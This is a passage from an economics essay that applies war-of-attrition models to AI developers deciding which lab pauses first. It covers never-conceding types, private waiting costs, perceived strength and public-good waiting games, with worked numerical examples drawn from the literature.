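Suppose each lab has a 1% chance of being one that never concedes, perhaps because it has committed itself, cannot stop or gains from waiting. Otherwise it is an ordinary lab, meaning one that is willing to concede at some point. Its rival knows the odds but not which kind of lab it faces.

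The condition for indifference is the same as before, except that A's rate of 0.1 per month now has to allow for the possibility that it never concedes. A's survival curve is therefore still e^(−0.1*t*). But it cannot fall below 1%, because a never-conceding A is always still there. It reaches 1% after

ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46 months

and by then every ordinary A would have given in. B concedes twice as fast, so its curve reaches 1% after ln(100)/0.2 ≈ 23 months.

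These two dates can't both be right. At month 23, A would know that a B still in the standoff will never concede, so an ordinary A would concede immediately. A has a 10% chance of lasting until month 23: a 9% chance of being ordinary and lasting that long, and a 1% chance of being the type that never concedes. So if the standoff reached month 23, there would be a 90% chance that A conceded then.

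An ordinary B that planned to concede a few days before month 23 would wait instead, because waiting those few days would give it a 90% chance of winning 10. But if B stops conceding before month 23, A has no reason to wait through those last days. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) explains that both sides' willingness to concede must therefore run out on the same date.

The rates are fixed, so only the very start can adjust. An immediate concession by B would make B run out even sooner, so it must be A that has one. Without it, A's survival curve would be at 10% in month 23, ten times too high. If *q* is A's probability of conceding at the very start,

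(1 − *q*) × 0.1 = 0.01, so *q* = 0.9

A now wins only about 7% of the time, compared with 67% in the exponential equilibrium. The concession rates are the same, but A's slower rate, which helped it win before, now hurts its odds. At that rate, A would take twice as long as B to prove that it will never give in, so it has to make up the difference by conceding with some probability on the first day.

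If the labs have different chances *z*_A and *z*_B of being never-conceding, and concession rates *h*_A and *h*_B, A's probability of immediate concession is

*q* = 1 − *z*_A / *z*_B^(*h*_A/*h*_B)

whenever this is positive. If it is negative, B is the lab that must concede immediately with some probability.

Each lab becomes more convinced of its rival's stubbornness as the standoff goes on.

| Time since the start | Chance that an A still holding out will never concede | Chance that a B still holding out will never concede |
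|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 10% | 1% |
| 6 months | 18% | 3% |
| 12 months | 33% | 11% |
| 18 months | 60% | 37% |
| 23 months | 100% | 100% |

A's reputation improves tenfold on the first day, simply because an ordinary A would probably have conceded by then.

After the first day, the labs concede at the old rates, so A is again twice as likely as B to hold out longer. That is still true if they are deadlocked after a month, but the standoff has only a 7% chance of lasting that long, compared with 74% in the exponential equilibrium.

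The less likely each lab is to be one that never concedes, the more likely A is to concede immediately. If the chance is 10% for each lab, A concedes at the start with probability 0.68. If it is one in ten thousand, the probability is 0.99. With a smaller chance, both labs take longer to reach the point where only a lab that never concedes would still be holding out. The difference between their times is then larger, and A has to concede at the start more often to close it. If the chance is exactly zero, neither lab has to reach that point, and the whole continuum of equilibria returns.

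### When common sense returns

When the model includes labs that never concede, changing a lab's stake or waiting cost has the effects most people would expect. The table compares the model without such labs to a version in which each lab has a 1% chance of being one.

| Change to lab A | A's chance of winning, exponential equilibrium | Immediate concession with never-conceding parties | A's chance of winning with never-conceding parties |
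|---|---|---|---|
| None (stake 5, waiting cost 1) | 67% | A, probability 0.90 | 7% |
| Stake rises to 8 | 56% | A, probability 0.60 | 22% |
| Stake falls to 3 | 77% | A, probability 0.96 | 3% |
| Waiting cost rises to 2 | 80% | A, probability 0.97 | 3% |
| Waiting cost falls to 0.25 | 33% | B, probability 0.90 | 93% |

A larger stake now helps A win, and a higher waiting cost hurts its chances. In the third row, the government's payment to A for pausing first makes A itself more likely to pause immediately, as the government presumably intended.

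Abreu and Gul use this kind of standoff to explain bargaining. Two parties dividing something of value each begin by demanding a share. Each might be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and rejects anything less. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be stubborn, but changing its demand reveals that it isn't, and it then does best to accept the other side's terms almost immediately. The bargaining becomes a war of attrition over who accepts the other's demand. As long as both sides can make offers frequently, the outcome doesn't depend on who makes them or in what order.

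This is close to a standoff in which two labs both want to pause but disagree about who should bear more of the burden. Suppose the benefits of a pause lose value at a rate of 10% a month while the labs argue. Each lab demands 60% of the benefits and has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The labs are equally strong, so neither has to concede immediately. If A demands 70% instead, B would get only 30% by giving in, so B has more to gain by holding out and less to lose by delay. Its break-even wait doubles from five months to ten. A must then concede more slowly to keep B indifferent, so A takes longer than B to reach the point where only a stubborn lab would still be holding out. To offset this, A has to concede at the very start with probability 0.68. Demanding more therefore weakens a lab's position, unless it also makes the lab seem more likely to be stubborn.

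If stubborn types are very rare but come with a wide range of demands, delay disappears, and each side's share is inversely proportional to its impatience. A lab that discounts the future twice as fast as its rival gets a third of the total.

Kambe (1994), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, obtained similar results. In his model, a player can become unable to accept less than its first demand, either because it was stubborn from the start or because it has built a reputation for being uncompromising. A player has more bargaining power if it is more patient or more likely to be uncompromising. In the published version (1999), the players can agree immediately even though either might be stubborn.

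### Payoffs that change at random

A second challenge to the exponential equilibrium doesn't require a party that might never concede. In *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) let the players' payoffs during the standoff vary at random and assume that the players would get different payoffs from conceding. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan depends only on current conditions. Only pure equilibria survive, so current conditions determine who concedes, and neither player randomizes. The result holds however small the randomness and the difference between the players are.

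Two firms sharing a market with fluctuating profits give a rough idea of why. Either firm can leave and sell its assets, and the one that stays gets a monopoly. Each has an exit level, the profit at which it would leave even if it were sure its rival would stay. The firm with more valuable assets has the higher exit level, because leaving is worth more to it. A firm never leaves while profits are above its exit level, because it would do better to wait even if its rival stayed. For both firms to be indifferent between staying and leaving over a range of profits, the top of that range would have to equal both exit levels, which is possible only if the levels are the same.

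*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) found that some kinds of randomizing are still possible. In its example, the firm with less valuable assets might leave whenever profits are exactly at its exit level. The other firm leaves for certain, but only if profits fall further. It stays on below its own exit level because its rival might leave first.

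The games are nearly the same, but the two teams disagree because they define mixed strategies differently. Georgiadis and colleagues let a player concede at a rate that varies with conditions, so the player has practically no chance of conceding at any one exact level of profit. Décamps and colleagues also allow the chance of conceding to be concentrated at single points, as when a firm reconsiders its future whenever profits reach a certain figure. They show that when the players are unequal, every mixed equilibrium that depends only on current conditions must include such points.

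So the firm with the stronger reason to stay can still leave first, but it doesn't concede at a steady rate. Its chance of leaving depends on how often the market reaches a particular level. Décamps and colleagues suggest checking this with data on the firms' market values, which should move in opposite directions while both firms might still leave. In the standard mixed equilibrium between equal firms, both values would stay constant.

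Pure equilibria don't always favour the stronger firm either. In the most obvious one, the firm with more valuable assets leaves at its exit level and the other, stronger firm stays. But if the firms differ only a little, there is also an equilibrium in which the stronger firm leaves first because its rival never will. Décamps and colleagues note that this equilibrium fails a common test of whether a plan still makes sense if the other player might make small mistakes, though a more complicated version may pass.

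Gieczewski gets a clearer answer by modeling a different kind of change in conditions. In the game of Georgiadis and colleagues, a change affects both players in the same way, as a fall in demand for AI would affect two developers. In Gieczewski's game, a change helps one player and hurts the other, as a large customer's move from one developer to the other would.

When conditions favour one player strongly enough, it gains by fighting on, so its rival must concede. When conditions are slightly less favourable, the player still holds on because it expects them to reach that point soon. The same reasoning applies to the other player from the opposite extreme, so only one equilibrium remains. Both players fight while conditions stay within a middle range, and a player concedes once conditions turn far enough against it. A player is more likely to win if its prize is larger or it loses less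 by waiting.

Gieczewski then lets conditions change more and more slowly, until the game is almost the basic war of attrition. If one player has a longer break-even wait, the other concedes immediately. Lab A therefore gives in to lab B on the first day, as before, but here neither lab is unsure whether the other is stubborn.

### Is the never-conceding party an arbitrary assumption?

An outcome that depends on a 1% chance of stubbornness can look contrived. Abreu and Gul accept that their theory is open to this objection, but they argue that the standard theory of bargaining is no better, because its whole outcome depends on a slight impatience between one offer and the next. When many divisions are possible, any theory that picks one will probably rely on some small detail. Abreu and Gul prefer to rely on stubbornness because a small initial doubt can become a large one during the standoff.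 In the example of lab A and lab B, the chance that A will never concede, given that it is still holding out, rises from 1% to 33% within a year.

A party that never concedes can still be rational. Levin describes it as a player with negative waiting costs. Myatt points to earlier work on declining industries, in which some firms can stay profitable forever even with a competitor. An AI developer that gains from waiting, or believes it does, would be in the same position, and it seems hard to be more than 99% sure that a given developer is not.

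Myatt changes the game in three ways, and each leaves a single equilibrium, so the result also doesn't depend on stubbornness alone. In the first, a player that tries to quit may fail and be forced to fight forever. In the second, the winner pays for part of the time it had planned to fight but didn't need to. This would happen if a lab set aside money for a two-year standoff and couldn't recover all of it when its rival gave in after a month. In the third, the game has a distant time limit, after which chance decides the winner.

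All three changes make extreme threats costly. In the basic game, A can win by planning never to concede, and the plan costs A nothing because B always gives in at once. If B might not give in, A could have to carry out the threat and lose money every month for as long as B held out. An ordinary A wouldn't do that, so B has less reason to fear the threat. These changes and Gieczewski's slowly changing conditions are good reasons to think the exponential equilibrium is fragile when the labs are unequal and know it.

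It is less clear that the lab with more at stake must win, because that result depends on the labs having similar chances of being the type that never concedes. Suppose that chance is 1% for B and 10% for A. Then neither lab concedes at the very start, any lab that will ever concede has done so by month 23, and A wins about two times in three, as in the exponential equilibrium. If A's chance is 20%, B must concede at the very start with probability 0.75. Gieczewski mentions a more extreme case. If one player has any chance of being stubborn, however small, and the other is known not to be stubborn, that second player must surrender immediately, whatever the stakes.

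Making both companies' chances of never conceding smaller doesn't remove this problem unless the chances stay similar. If B's chance is one in a million, A needs a chance of only one in a thousand to avoid conceding immediately. It would be hard to tell those two numbers apart for a real company, let alone get both companies to agree on them. The theory can predict a single winner given these chances, but that winner could be a small lab with a reputation for fanaticism rather than a large one with twice as much to gain.

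## When waiting costs are private

AI developers don't publish what a month of racing costs them or what they would gain by pausing second. In the private-cost game, each lab knows its own stake and waiting cost but only a probability distribution for its rival's.

Here too, only the ratio of a lab's stake *v* to its monthly loss *c* from waiting matters, even if its rival knows neither. Suppose a plan gives the lab a probability *p* of winning and an expected wait of *m* months. Its expected net gain is then *pv* − *cm*. Dividing by *c* gives *p*(*v*/*c*) − *m*, and the same plan maximizes both. A lab with a stake of $600 million that loses $50 million a month will therefore behave exactly like one with a stake of $1.2 billion that loses $100 million a month. Both have a break-even wait of twelve months, which is all a rival would want to know. Economists call this private number, *v*/*c*,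 the lab's type.

### How long each type holds out

Suppose both labs' types come from the same distribution *F*, with density *f*, and both labs know this. In a symmetric equilibrium, they follow the same rule, under which a lab with a longer break-even wait holds out longer. After *t* months, every type below a cut-off *y* has conceded, and *y* rises with *t*.

In the next short time d*t*, the cut-off rises by d*y*. A rival that is still holding out concedes in that time with probability *f*(*y*)d*y*/(1 − *F*(*y*)). A lab whose own type is exactly *y* must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer, so its possible gain, *y* times that probability, must equal the time it spends:

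d*t* = *y* *f*(*y*) d*y* / (1 − *F*(*y*))

Adding this up from the weakest type to type *w* gives the time at which type *w* concedes. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is

*T*(*w*) = −*w* − ln(1 − *w*)

so type 0.5 waits 0.19 and type 0.9 waits 1.40. The table takes the unit to be a year.

| Break-even wait | Planned hold-out | Chance of winning | Expected net gain, in months of waiting cost |
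|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 months | 25% | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 2.3 months | 50% | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 7.6 months | 75% | 3.4 |
| 10.8 months | 16.8 months | 90% | 4.9 |

The lab in the last row is willing to wait up to six months after its spending on waiting has reached the value of the prize. This is rational because it can't recover what it has already spent, and until month 16.8 its rival is likely enough to concede soon that another week of waiting is worth the money.

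In this equilibrium the stronger lab always wins. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) credits the solution to the biologists Bishop and Cannings, and notes that it removes an odd feature of Maynard Smith's model, in which contestants gain nothing on average by competing. Here every type above zero expects to gain. The standoff is also shorter, lasting two months on average, compared with three if both labs were known to have a break-even wait of six months and played the exponential equilibrium.

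When waiting costs are private, each type of lab has one best date to concede, so no lab has to randomize or be indifferent among many dates. A lab's behaviour looks random only to a rival that doesn't know its type. Small errors also do less damage. If a lab with a break-even wait of six months underestimates its rival's concession rate by 5%, it would concede after 2.0 months instead of 2.3. In the exponential equilibrium, the same error would make it concede at once.

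### Does the exponential curve survive?

With types spread this widely, the share of labs still holding out does not fall exponentially. An exponential decline needs a constant concession rate, but here the rate falls because weak types leave first and the remaining labs are harder to outlast. About 35% of labs would concede in the first month. The concession rate is 0.23 per month at the end of that month and 0.10 after a year. It then levels off towards 0.083, so only the tail of the curve is close to exponential.

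The condition that produced the exponential curve is still there, however. In any equilibrium of the private-cost game, including those in which the labs behave differently, Nalebuff and Riley's equations imply that while both labs may still concede,

B's concession rate = 1 / (break-even wait of the type of A that is conceding now)

and the same is true with the labs exchanged. The known-stakes formula was identical, except that A had only one possible type.

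Suppose each lab knows the other's break-even wait to within a narrow range, 4.9 to 5.1 months for A and 9.8 to 10.2 months for B. Whichever types are conceding, B's concession rate must then lie between 0.196 and 0.204 per month, and A's between 0.098 and 0.102. As the ranges shrink, the rates approach 0.2 and 0.1, their values in the known-stakes game, and the survival curves become exponential.

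The private differences still decide who concedes when. If both labs' break-even waits are spread evenly between 5.9 and 6.1 months, a lab at 5.95 plans to hold out for 1.7 months and a lab at 6.05 for 8.3. A difference of about three days in the break-even wait changes the planned date by more than six months. This illustrates Harsanyi's defence of mixed strategies, in which each lab follows a definite plan but its rival can describe that plan only by odds. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, prove such a convergence for a related contest in which both sides pay their own full bid. They report that Milgrom and Weber had found the same for symmetric equilibria of the war of attrition.

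The fragility returns along with the exponential curve. If types range from 5.9 to 6.1 months, a lab of any type that underestimated its rival's concession rate by 5% would concede on the first day.

The odd result about stakes also returns. In the example with A near five months and B near ten, every possible B is stronger than every possible A, yet there is an equilibrium without immediate concession in which A wins about two times in three. The earlier example gave the intuitive result because the labs looked alike and used the same rule; private waiting costs alone would not have been enough to produce it.

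The game still has more than one equilibrium when waiting costs are private. If even the weakest type can gain by waiting, as here, either lab may concede at the start with a probability the theory does not determine. As each lab's range of possible types narrows, these equilibria converge to the continuum of equilibria in the game with known stakes.

### Unequal behaviour between equal labs

Two labs that look identical may still behave differently. Nalebuff and Riley prove that the private-cost game has a continuum of equilibria in which one side is aggressive and the other passive, even though both sides' waiting costs are drawn from the same distribution.

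In one of these equilibria, with break-even waits again spread evenly between zero and a year, a lab B with a break-even wait of six months holds out for 0.29 years (about three and a half months). A lab A with the same break-even wait holds out for 0.12 years (about six weeks). This B outlasts any A whose break-even wait is below eight months. Across all break-even waits, B wins 61% of the time. Other equilibria in the family are more lopsided, and B's chance of winning can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

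Each lab's behaviour is a best response to the other's. A gives up early because B is stubborn, which in turn makes it worthwhile for B to be stubborn. A visible difference unrelated to the payoffs is enough to determine which lab is the stubborn one. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this could explain animal pecking orders based on age or another visible trait. The orders would not be absolute, because an unusually strong animal of low rank would sometimes seriously challenge a higher-ranked one. For AI developers, the visible difference might be size, nationality or who paused last time.

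These unequal equilibria are harder to dismiss than the extreme one in which A always concedes at once and B never does. Every type of each lab would do strictly worse by choosing any other date, so these equilibria meet Maynard Smith's condition for evolutionary stability, which the extreme one does not.

### Who pays for closing a deficit

The best-known model built on private costs of delay concerns government budgets. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) ask why countries let debt grow for years when everyone agrees that taxes must rise eventually. They argue that each group hopes another will carry the heavier share of the tax burden. A group concedes by accepting that share, which is also one way a developer could concede in a pause standoff.

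Alesina and Drazen's main example is France in the 1920s. The parties agreed that the deficit had to be eliminated, but the Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fall mostly on the poor, and the Socialists wanted a levy on capital. The deadlock prevented any action for eighteen months, while inflation rose sharply and capital left the country. In 1926 Raymond Poincaré's government stabilized the budget with a programme much like the one he had proposed in 1924. Alesina and Drazen see this as typical of a war of attrition, in which a party eventually accepts terms it had earlier called unacceptable.

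The model has two groups. The one that concedes pays a share *α*, more than half, of the new taxes, and the other pays the rest. Until one concedes, they split the existing taxes equally, but each franc raised by those taxes, mainly inflation, causes a group an additional loss of *θ*, which only that group knows. A group's stake is proportional to 2*α* − 1, the difference between the two shares. Its waiting cost is proportional to *θ* + ½ − *α*, because conceding replaces a burden of *θ* + ½ with one of *α*.

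The split therefore affects both parts of the break-even wait. For a group with *θ* = 0.5, if the heavier share rises from 60% to 75%, the group's stake grows 2.5-fold and its waiting cost falls by more than a third, so its break-even wait quadruples. Alesina and Drazen find that more unequal shares lengthen the expected delay, and that with equal shares the groups stabilize at once. Splitting the burden of a pause more evenly should shorten a standoff for the same reason. Alesina and Drazen also find that anything that makes delay less painful for everyone, such as linking wages to inflation, lengthens the delay.

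As the deadlock continues, each group learns that its rival's cost of delay is not among the highest, because a group with a very high cost would already have conceded. In their account, this gradual learning causes the delay. They argue that if everyone knew which group had the highest cost, that group would concede immediately. That is too strong as a general claim, because immediate concession by the weaker side is only one of the equilibria when costs are known. They also set aside the unequal equilibria of their own model, because they wanted to show that sensible groups might delay at all.

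### Developers that gain by waiting

A group whose *θ* is below *α* − ½ would never concede, since inflation hurts it less than paying the heavier share would. Alesina and Drazen mostly rule such groups out. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, build their model around the possibility that one side never concedes.

Two firms share a market that may be too small for both, and each knows only its own costs. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) gives a simplified version. Suppose each firm has revenue of 100 a month while they share the market, and a firm left alone has revenue of 400. A firm with running costs of 200 loses 100 a month by staying and would make 200 a month if its rival left. If it discounts future profits at 10% a month, the prize is worth 2,000 and its break-even wait is twenty months. A firm with costs of 300 has a break-even wait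 of only five months. A firm's private running costs change both the prize and the cost of waiting, but the game still depends only on the ratio of the two. A firm with costs of 90 makes money even while it shares the market, so it never leaves.

If each lab has some chance of gaining by waiting, there is only one equilibrium. In the earlier example of two labs that looked alike but behaved differently, the aggressive lab B is about twice as likely as A to be still holding out late in the standoff. If each lab had the same 1% chance of gaining by waiting, all of A's ordinary types would concede while some of B's were still holding out. But the last ordinary types of both labs must concede on the same date, as in the known-stakes game with never-conceding parties. That happens only if the labs behave the same way, so two labs that look alike must also behave alike, and the stronger lab wins.

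In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, ordinary firms also leave no later, and usually earlier, if their rival is more likely to be one that never leaves. By the same reasoning, a lab would have a reason to pause sooner if it began to suspect that its rival was profiting from the race.

### When one lab looks weaker

Developers rarely look alike. One has more cash, while another has more cautious owners. A developer's perceived strength is what its rival believes about its break-even wait, and those beliefs can be wrong about that particular developer. Myatt asked whether perceived or true strength determines the winner. To answer this, he needed a single equilibrium, and one way he got it was by imposing a deadline.

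As in the earlier deadline example, a coin toss then decides which lab wins. With *s* months left, holding on for the toss is worthwhile for any lab whose break-even wait exceeds 2*s*. This cut-off is the same for both labs, so the last types to concede before the final wait begins must be equally strong on both sides. When stakes were known and unequal, a deadline ruled out the mixed equilibrium because holding on for the toss became worthwhile at different times for the two labs. Here each lab has many possible types, so one of them is always at the cut-off.

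That fixes the end of the standoff, and we can work backwards from there. At the end, the two types about to concede have the same break-even wait, so the labs must concede at the same rate. But suppose the rival, B, thinks A is weaker, meaning that very strong types of A are scarcer. Any given rise in A's cut-off then eliminates a larger share of the remaining A's, so A's cut-off must rise more slowly than B's to keep the rates equal. Because the two cut-offs meet at the end, A's must have been higher before then. At each earlier date, the type of A that concedes is therefore stronger than the type of B that concedes. So if an A and a B have the same true break-even wait, the A concedes first.

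In one of Myatt's examples, beliefs about each lab's break-even wait follow an exponential distribution. If his unit of time is a year, the average wait is eight months for A and twelve for B. Suppose A's true break-even wait is 5.5 months, the median of its distribution. There is then a 37% chance that A's break-even wait is longer than B's. His formulas give the following results for different deadlines.

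| Deadline | How long this A holds out | How long an equally strong B holds out | This A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 days | 59 days | 28% |
| 10 years | 17 days | 93 days | 15% |
| 100 years | 9 days | 140 days | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 3 days | 305 days | 3% |

Myatt proves that as the deadline is moved later without limit, the lab perceived as weaker concedes almost immediately, even if it is actually stronger. A lab can credibly threaten to hold out for a very long time only if it might really have a very long break-even wait. In this example, B is 12 times as likely as A to have a break-even wait above five years, and 148 times as likely to have one above ten.

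The table also shows that outcomes approach the limit slowly. With a deadline a year away, true strength still matters a good deal, and this A wins more than a quarter of the time. The limit applies only to standoffs that might last ten thousand years, so it has little practical use for AI developers. Myatt acknowledges this, describing the weaker party's exit in realistic cases as rapid rather than instant. The example is still useful for standoffs of ordinary length because it shows that looking weaker hurts this A's chances beyond what its true weakness would.

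The limiting result does not apply to all beliefs. Suppose A's break-even wait is equally likely to be anywhere from four to twelve months, and B's anywhere from six to twelve. A then looks weaker, but the strongest possible type is the same for both labs. With a vanishingly small chance of never conceding in place of a deadline, Myatt's formula gives A only a 14% chance of conceding at the very start. If A does not concede then, it gains a reputation for stubbornness and holds out longer than a B with the same break-even wait. For example, an A with a break-even wait of eight months outlasts any B whose break-even wait is below 8.7 months.

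### Why uncertainty helps the party it concerns

The outcome depends on the strongest types that a lab might turn out to be, so a lab can count as stronger even if its average break-even wait is shorter. Suppose A believes that B's break-even wait is normally distributed with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of one month, while B believes that A's has a mean of five months and a standard deviation of two. A is then about 200 times as likely as B to have a break-even wait above ten months. In Myatt's limit, A counts as the stronger party and B concedes.

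The published version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), keeps a more cautious form of this conclusion, that greater uncertainty about a player tends to strengthen that player. This makes the theory harder to apply, because two analysts could agree about a company's likely finances and still disagree about who would win if they disagreed about outcomes that both considered very improbable.

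Myatt criticizes Alesina and Drazen for drawing both groups' costs from the same distribution, which assumes that neither group is perceived as stronger. He thinks workers and property owners are unlikely to look equally able to endure inflation, so he expects one side to give in much faster than their model predicts. He cites their own remark that Britain stabilized quickly after the First World War, on terms that favoured the Conservatives' supporters, because the Conservatives were dominant. He takes this to mean that everybody could see which side was stronger.

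### A claim about bounded types

*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) seems to undercut this. It examines two standard ways of reducing the continuum of equilibria to one. The first adds a small chance that a party never concedes. The second, from Amann and Leininger, makes the winner spend slightly more the longer it had planned to hold out. Amann and Leininger justify this by observing that when the loser gives up, the winner is still fully engaged and can't stop spending at that exact moment.

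Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent when both parties' types come from the same distribution. They also state, in the abstract and in a formal proposition, that the methods select a single equilibrium if and only if types are bounded, meaning that there is a longest possible break-even wait. Exponential types are unbounded, yet Myatt proves that they give a single equilibrium under these same two methods, as well as with a deadline.

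The appendix resolves the conflict. The proof for unbounded types begins with an attempt to construct additional equilibria, which fails. Suppose A's types all concede by some finite date. The strongest types of B would then all want to stop just after that date, because planning to hold out longer now makes them worse off. But types of different strength can't stop on the same date in equilibrium. According to a note at the end of the proof, this contradicts the proposition, both methods select one equilibrium whether or not types are bounded, and the abstract and conclusion should be revised.

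So the corrected result agrees with Myatt's when the two parties look alike, as the paper assumes. Both select the symmetric equilibrium, in which the truly stronger lab wins. The paper's account of the game without these refinements also stands. Depending on the distribution, that game leaves undetermined either how aggressive one lab is relative to the other or how likely one of them is to concede at the start.

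### Hiding and exaggerating costs

If perceived strength decides the outcome, a developer should want its rivals to think it could race for years without much harm. The lab with a true break-even wait of 5.5 months, a waiting cost of $50 million a month and a deadline ten years away expects to gain about $17 million from a standoff with the stronger-looking lab in Myatt's example. If it could look as strong as that rival, with nothing else changed, its chance of winning would rise from 15% to 37% and its expected gain to about $55 million.

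In the exponential equilibrium, by contrast, a lab gains by exaggerating its waiting costs. Suppose lab A has a stake of 5 and loses 1 a month, but convinces B that it loses 2 a month, and both labs' expectations adjust accordingly. B then concedes at a rate of 0.4 per month, so A expects to wait two and a half months and lose 2.5 for a prize worth 5, a net gain of 2.5. In Myatt's equilibrium, the same lie would make A look weaker and encourage B to hold out. A developer that isn't sure which equilibrium it is in can't tell whether to exaggerate its costs or play them down, though playing them down is the better bet because the exponential equilibrium has weaknesses when the labs are unequal.

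Talk alone should not achieve much. Every lab, weak or strong, wants to look strong, so rivals have little reason to believe one that says it can wait comfortably. Admissions of weakness are easier to believe. A chief executive who says in public that the race is frightening may be telling rivals that each month of it costs his company a great deal. He may have good reasons to say so, such as winning support for regulation, but in a standoff it could make his rivals wait longer.

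A lab can also change its true waiting cost. If it pays for two years of computing in advance, it saves less money by pausing, so another month of racing adds less to its costs.

Disclosing its finances can weaken a lab's position in a standoff. Suppose a lab proves to everyone that its break-even wait is twelve months, to within a few days. Its rival discloses nothing, and outsiders estimate the rival's break-even wait at about six months but can't rule out fifteen. In Myatt's limit, the rival counts as stronger, so the lab that disclosed concedes almost at once, even though it probably has the longer break-even wait. The effect would be weaker in a standoff of realistic length, but it still gives developers a reason to resist financial transparency besides protecting trade secrets.

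Attempts to change perceptions may also explain why some standoffs last so long. Myatt's theory doesn't easily explain long standoffs, because it predicts that a standoff between visibly unequal parties ends quickly. He suggests that the party that looks weaker might hold out in the hope that new information will make it look like the stronger one. For example, a lab that expects to announce a large funding round in the spring would have a reason not to concede in the winter, even if everyone expects it to lose.

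## When a pause benefits everyone and several developers wait

A developer in a standoff may want its rival to pause first, and it may also want a pause regardless of who goes first. The stake measures only the first preference, because a developer that concedes still gets the benefits of the pause. The second preference raises the waiting cost, because a developer that badly wants a pause loses more in every month without one.

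A public good is a benefit that everybody gets, no matter who provides it. Bliss and Nalebuff's *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (1984) models people who each wait for somebody else to supply one and who are alike except for their private costs. Li's *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2026) extends the model to parties that visibly differ, as AI developers do.

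### When the labs know each other's values

Suppose a lab gets *b* from a pause if its rival pauses first, and *b* − *k* if the lab itself goes first. Its stake is the difference, *k*. The lab discounts future benefits at a rate *r*, so they are worth less to it the later they come.

Waiting delays the lab's net benefit of *b* − *k*, so its waiting cost is *r*(*b* − *k*). As in the basic model, the lab is indifferent between waiting and conceding if its rival's concession rate, *h*, satisfies

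*hk* = *r*(*b* − *k*), or *h* = *r*(*b* − *k*)/*k*

In one example, two labs have a discount rate of 10% a year, and going first costs each of them 1. The keen lab values the pause at 3 and the lukewarm lab values it at 2. The keen lab is indifferent between waiting and going first only if the lukewarm lab concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the lukewarm lab is indifferent only if the keen lab concedes at a rate of 0.1. In the exponential equilibrium, the keen lab therefore holds out for ten years on average and the lukewarm lab for five. The lab that wants the pause more gets its rival to go first two times in three.

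These numbers are the same as lab A's and lab B's, but in years instead of months. The discount rate sets the time scale. If dangerous systems were arriving so quickly that each month of delay destroyed 10% of the pause's value, the same standoff would last 3.3 months on average instead of 3.3 years.

In this equilibrium, a lab therefore holds out longer if it gains less by pausing second rather than first, or if it gains more from the pause. Either change shortens its break-even wait, *k*/(*r*(*b* − *k*)). If a large developer gains twice as much as a small one from the pause, and also twice as much from pausing second, the two have the same break-even wait and neither is favoured to hold out longer.

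The standoff is as wasteful as before. The two labs together expect a benefit of 3, but would have had 4 if either had conceded on the first day.

Even a threat to force a lab to stop might not shorten this standoff. *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Wang, 2022) adds random events that force a party out. Suppose a court has a 5% chance each year of ordering the keen lab to stop, on the same terms as if it had conceded. The lukewarm lab is still indifferent between waiting and pausing only if the keen lab stops at a total rate of 0.1 a year, so the keen lab's rate of pausing voluntarily falls to 0.05 and the average length of the standoff stays the same. As with the government payment for pausing first, this result depends on the labs adjusting their expectations to each other exactly as the exponential equilibrium requires.

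### When values are private

Suppose each lab values a pause at somewhere between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely, and only the lab itself knows its value. A lab still loses 1 by going first, and the discount rate is still 10% a year. Under Li's formulas, a lab that values the pause at 3 concedes after 1.2 years, one that values it at 2 after 4.1 years, and one that values it at 1.5 after 8.1 years. A lab that values it below 1 never concedes, because it would lose more by going first than it would gain from the pause.

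The labs that value the pause most now concede first, which reverses the earlier order, although the indifference condition is the same. A lab that values the pause at 3 is still willing to wait only while its rival's concession rate is above 0.2 a year. But its rival doesn't know its value, so labs of every type face the same rate. That rate starts at 0.3 and falls as the keenest labs concede. After 1.2 years it drops to 0.2, and a lab with a value of 3 concedes. A lab with a value of 2 waits until the rate reaches 0.1.

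This reversal can also occur when the values are known, as in Kambe's (2019) *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, where each party has some chance of being unable to concede. His example is a meeting that needs a volunteer, where somebody may have a sick relative and no way to prove it. If the keen lab and the lukewarm lab each have a 1% chance of being unable to pause, the keen lab concedes at the start with probability 0.9. Its rival goes first only 7% of the time, the same as for lab A in the earlier version with never-conceding parties.

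How long a lab waits depends on its rivals' beliefs about its value as well as on its true value. Li finds that if a party seems more likely to have a high value, its rivals expect it to act soon, so they wait longer. That party then has less to gain by waiting, and it concedes earlier than a rival with the same true value would.

For example, suppose one lab's value for the pause is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 4, and the other's is a single draw. The first lab looks keener on a pause because its average value is 2.7, against 2 for the second. If both labs actually value the pause at 2, the first plans to concede after 3.3 years and the second after 6.3. If both value it at 3, the first concedes at once, while the second would have waited 1.9 years. Overall, the first lab has a 49% chance of conceding on the first day. This is the public-good counterpart of Myatt's result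 on perceived strength.

The table shows which of two labs holds out longer. The first column of answers covers labs that differ only in their stakes, and the second covers labs that differ only in how much they value the pause.

| What the labs know | Labs differ in what they gain by going second | Labs differ in how much they value the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (exponential equilibrium) | The lab with less to gain | The lab that values it more |
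| Everything, except that either lab might never concede (same small chance for both) | The lab with more to gain | The lab that values it less |
| Only their own values, and the labs look alike | The lab with more to gain | The lab that values it less |
| Only their own values, which are equal, but the labs look different | Usually the lab that seems to have more to gain | The lab that seems to value it less |

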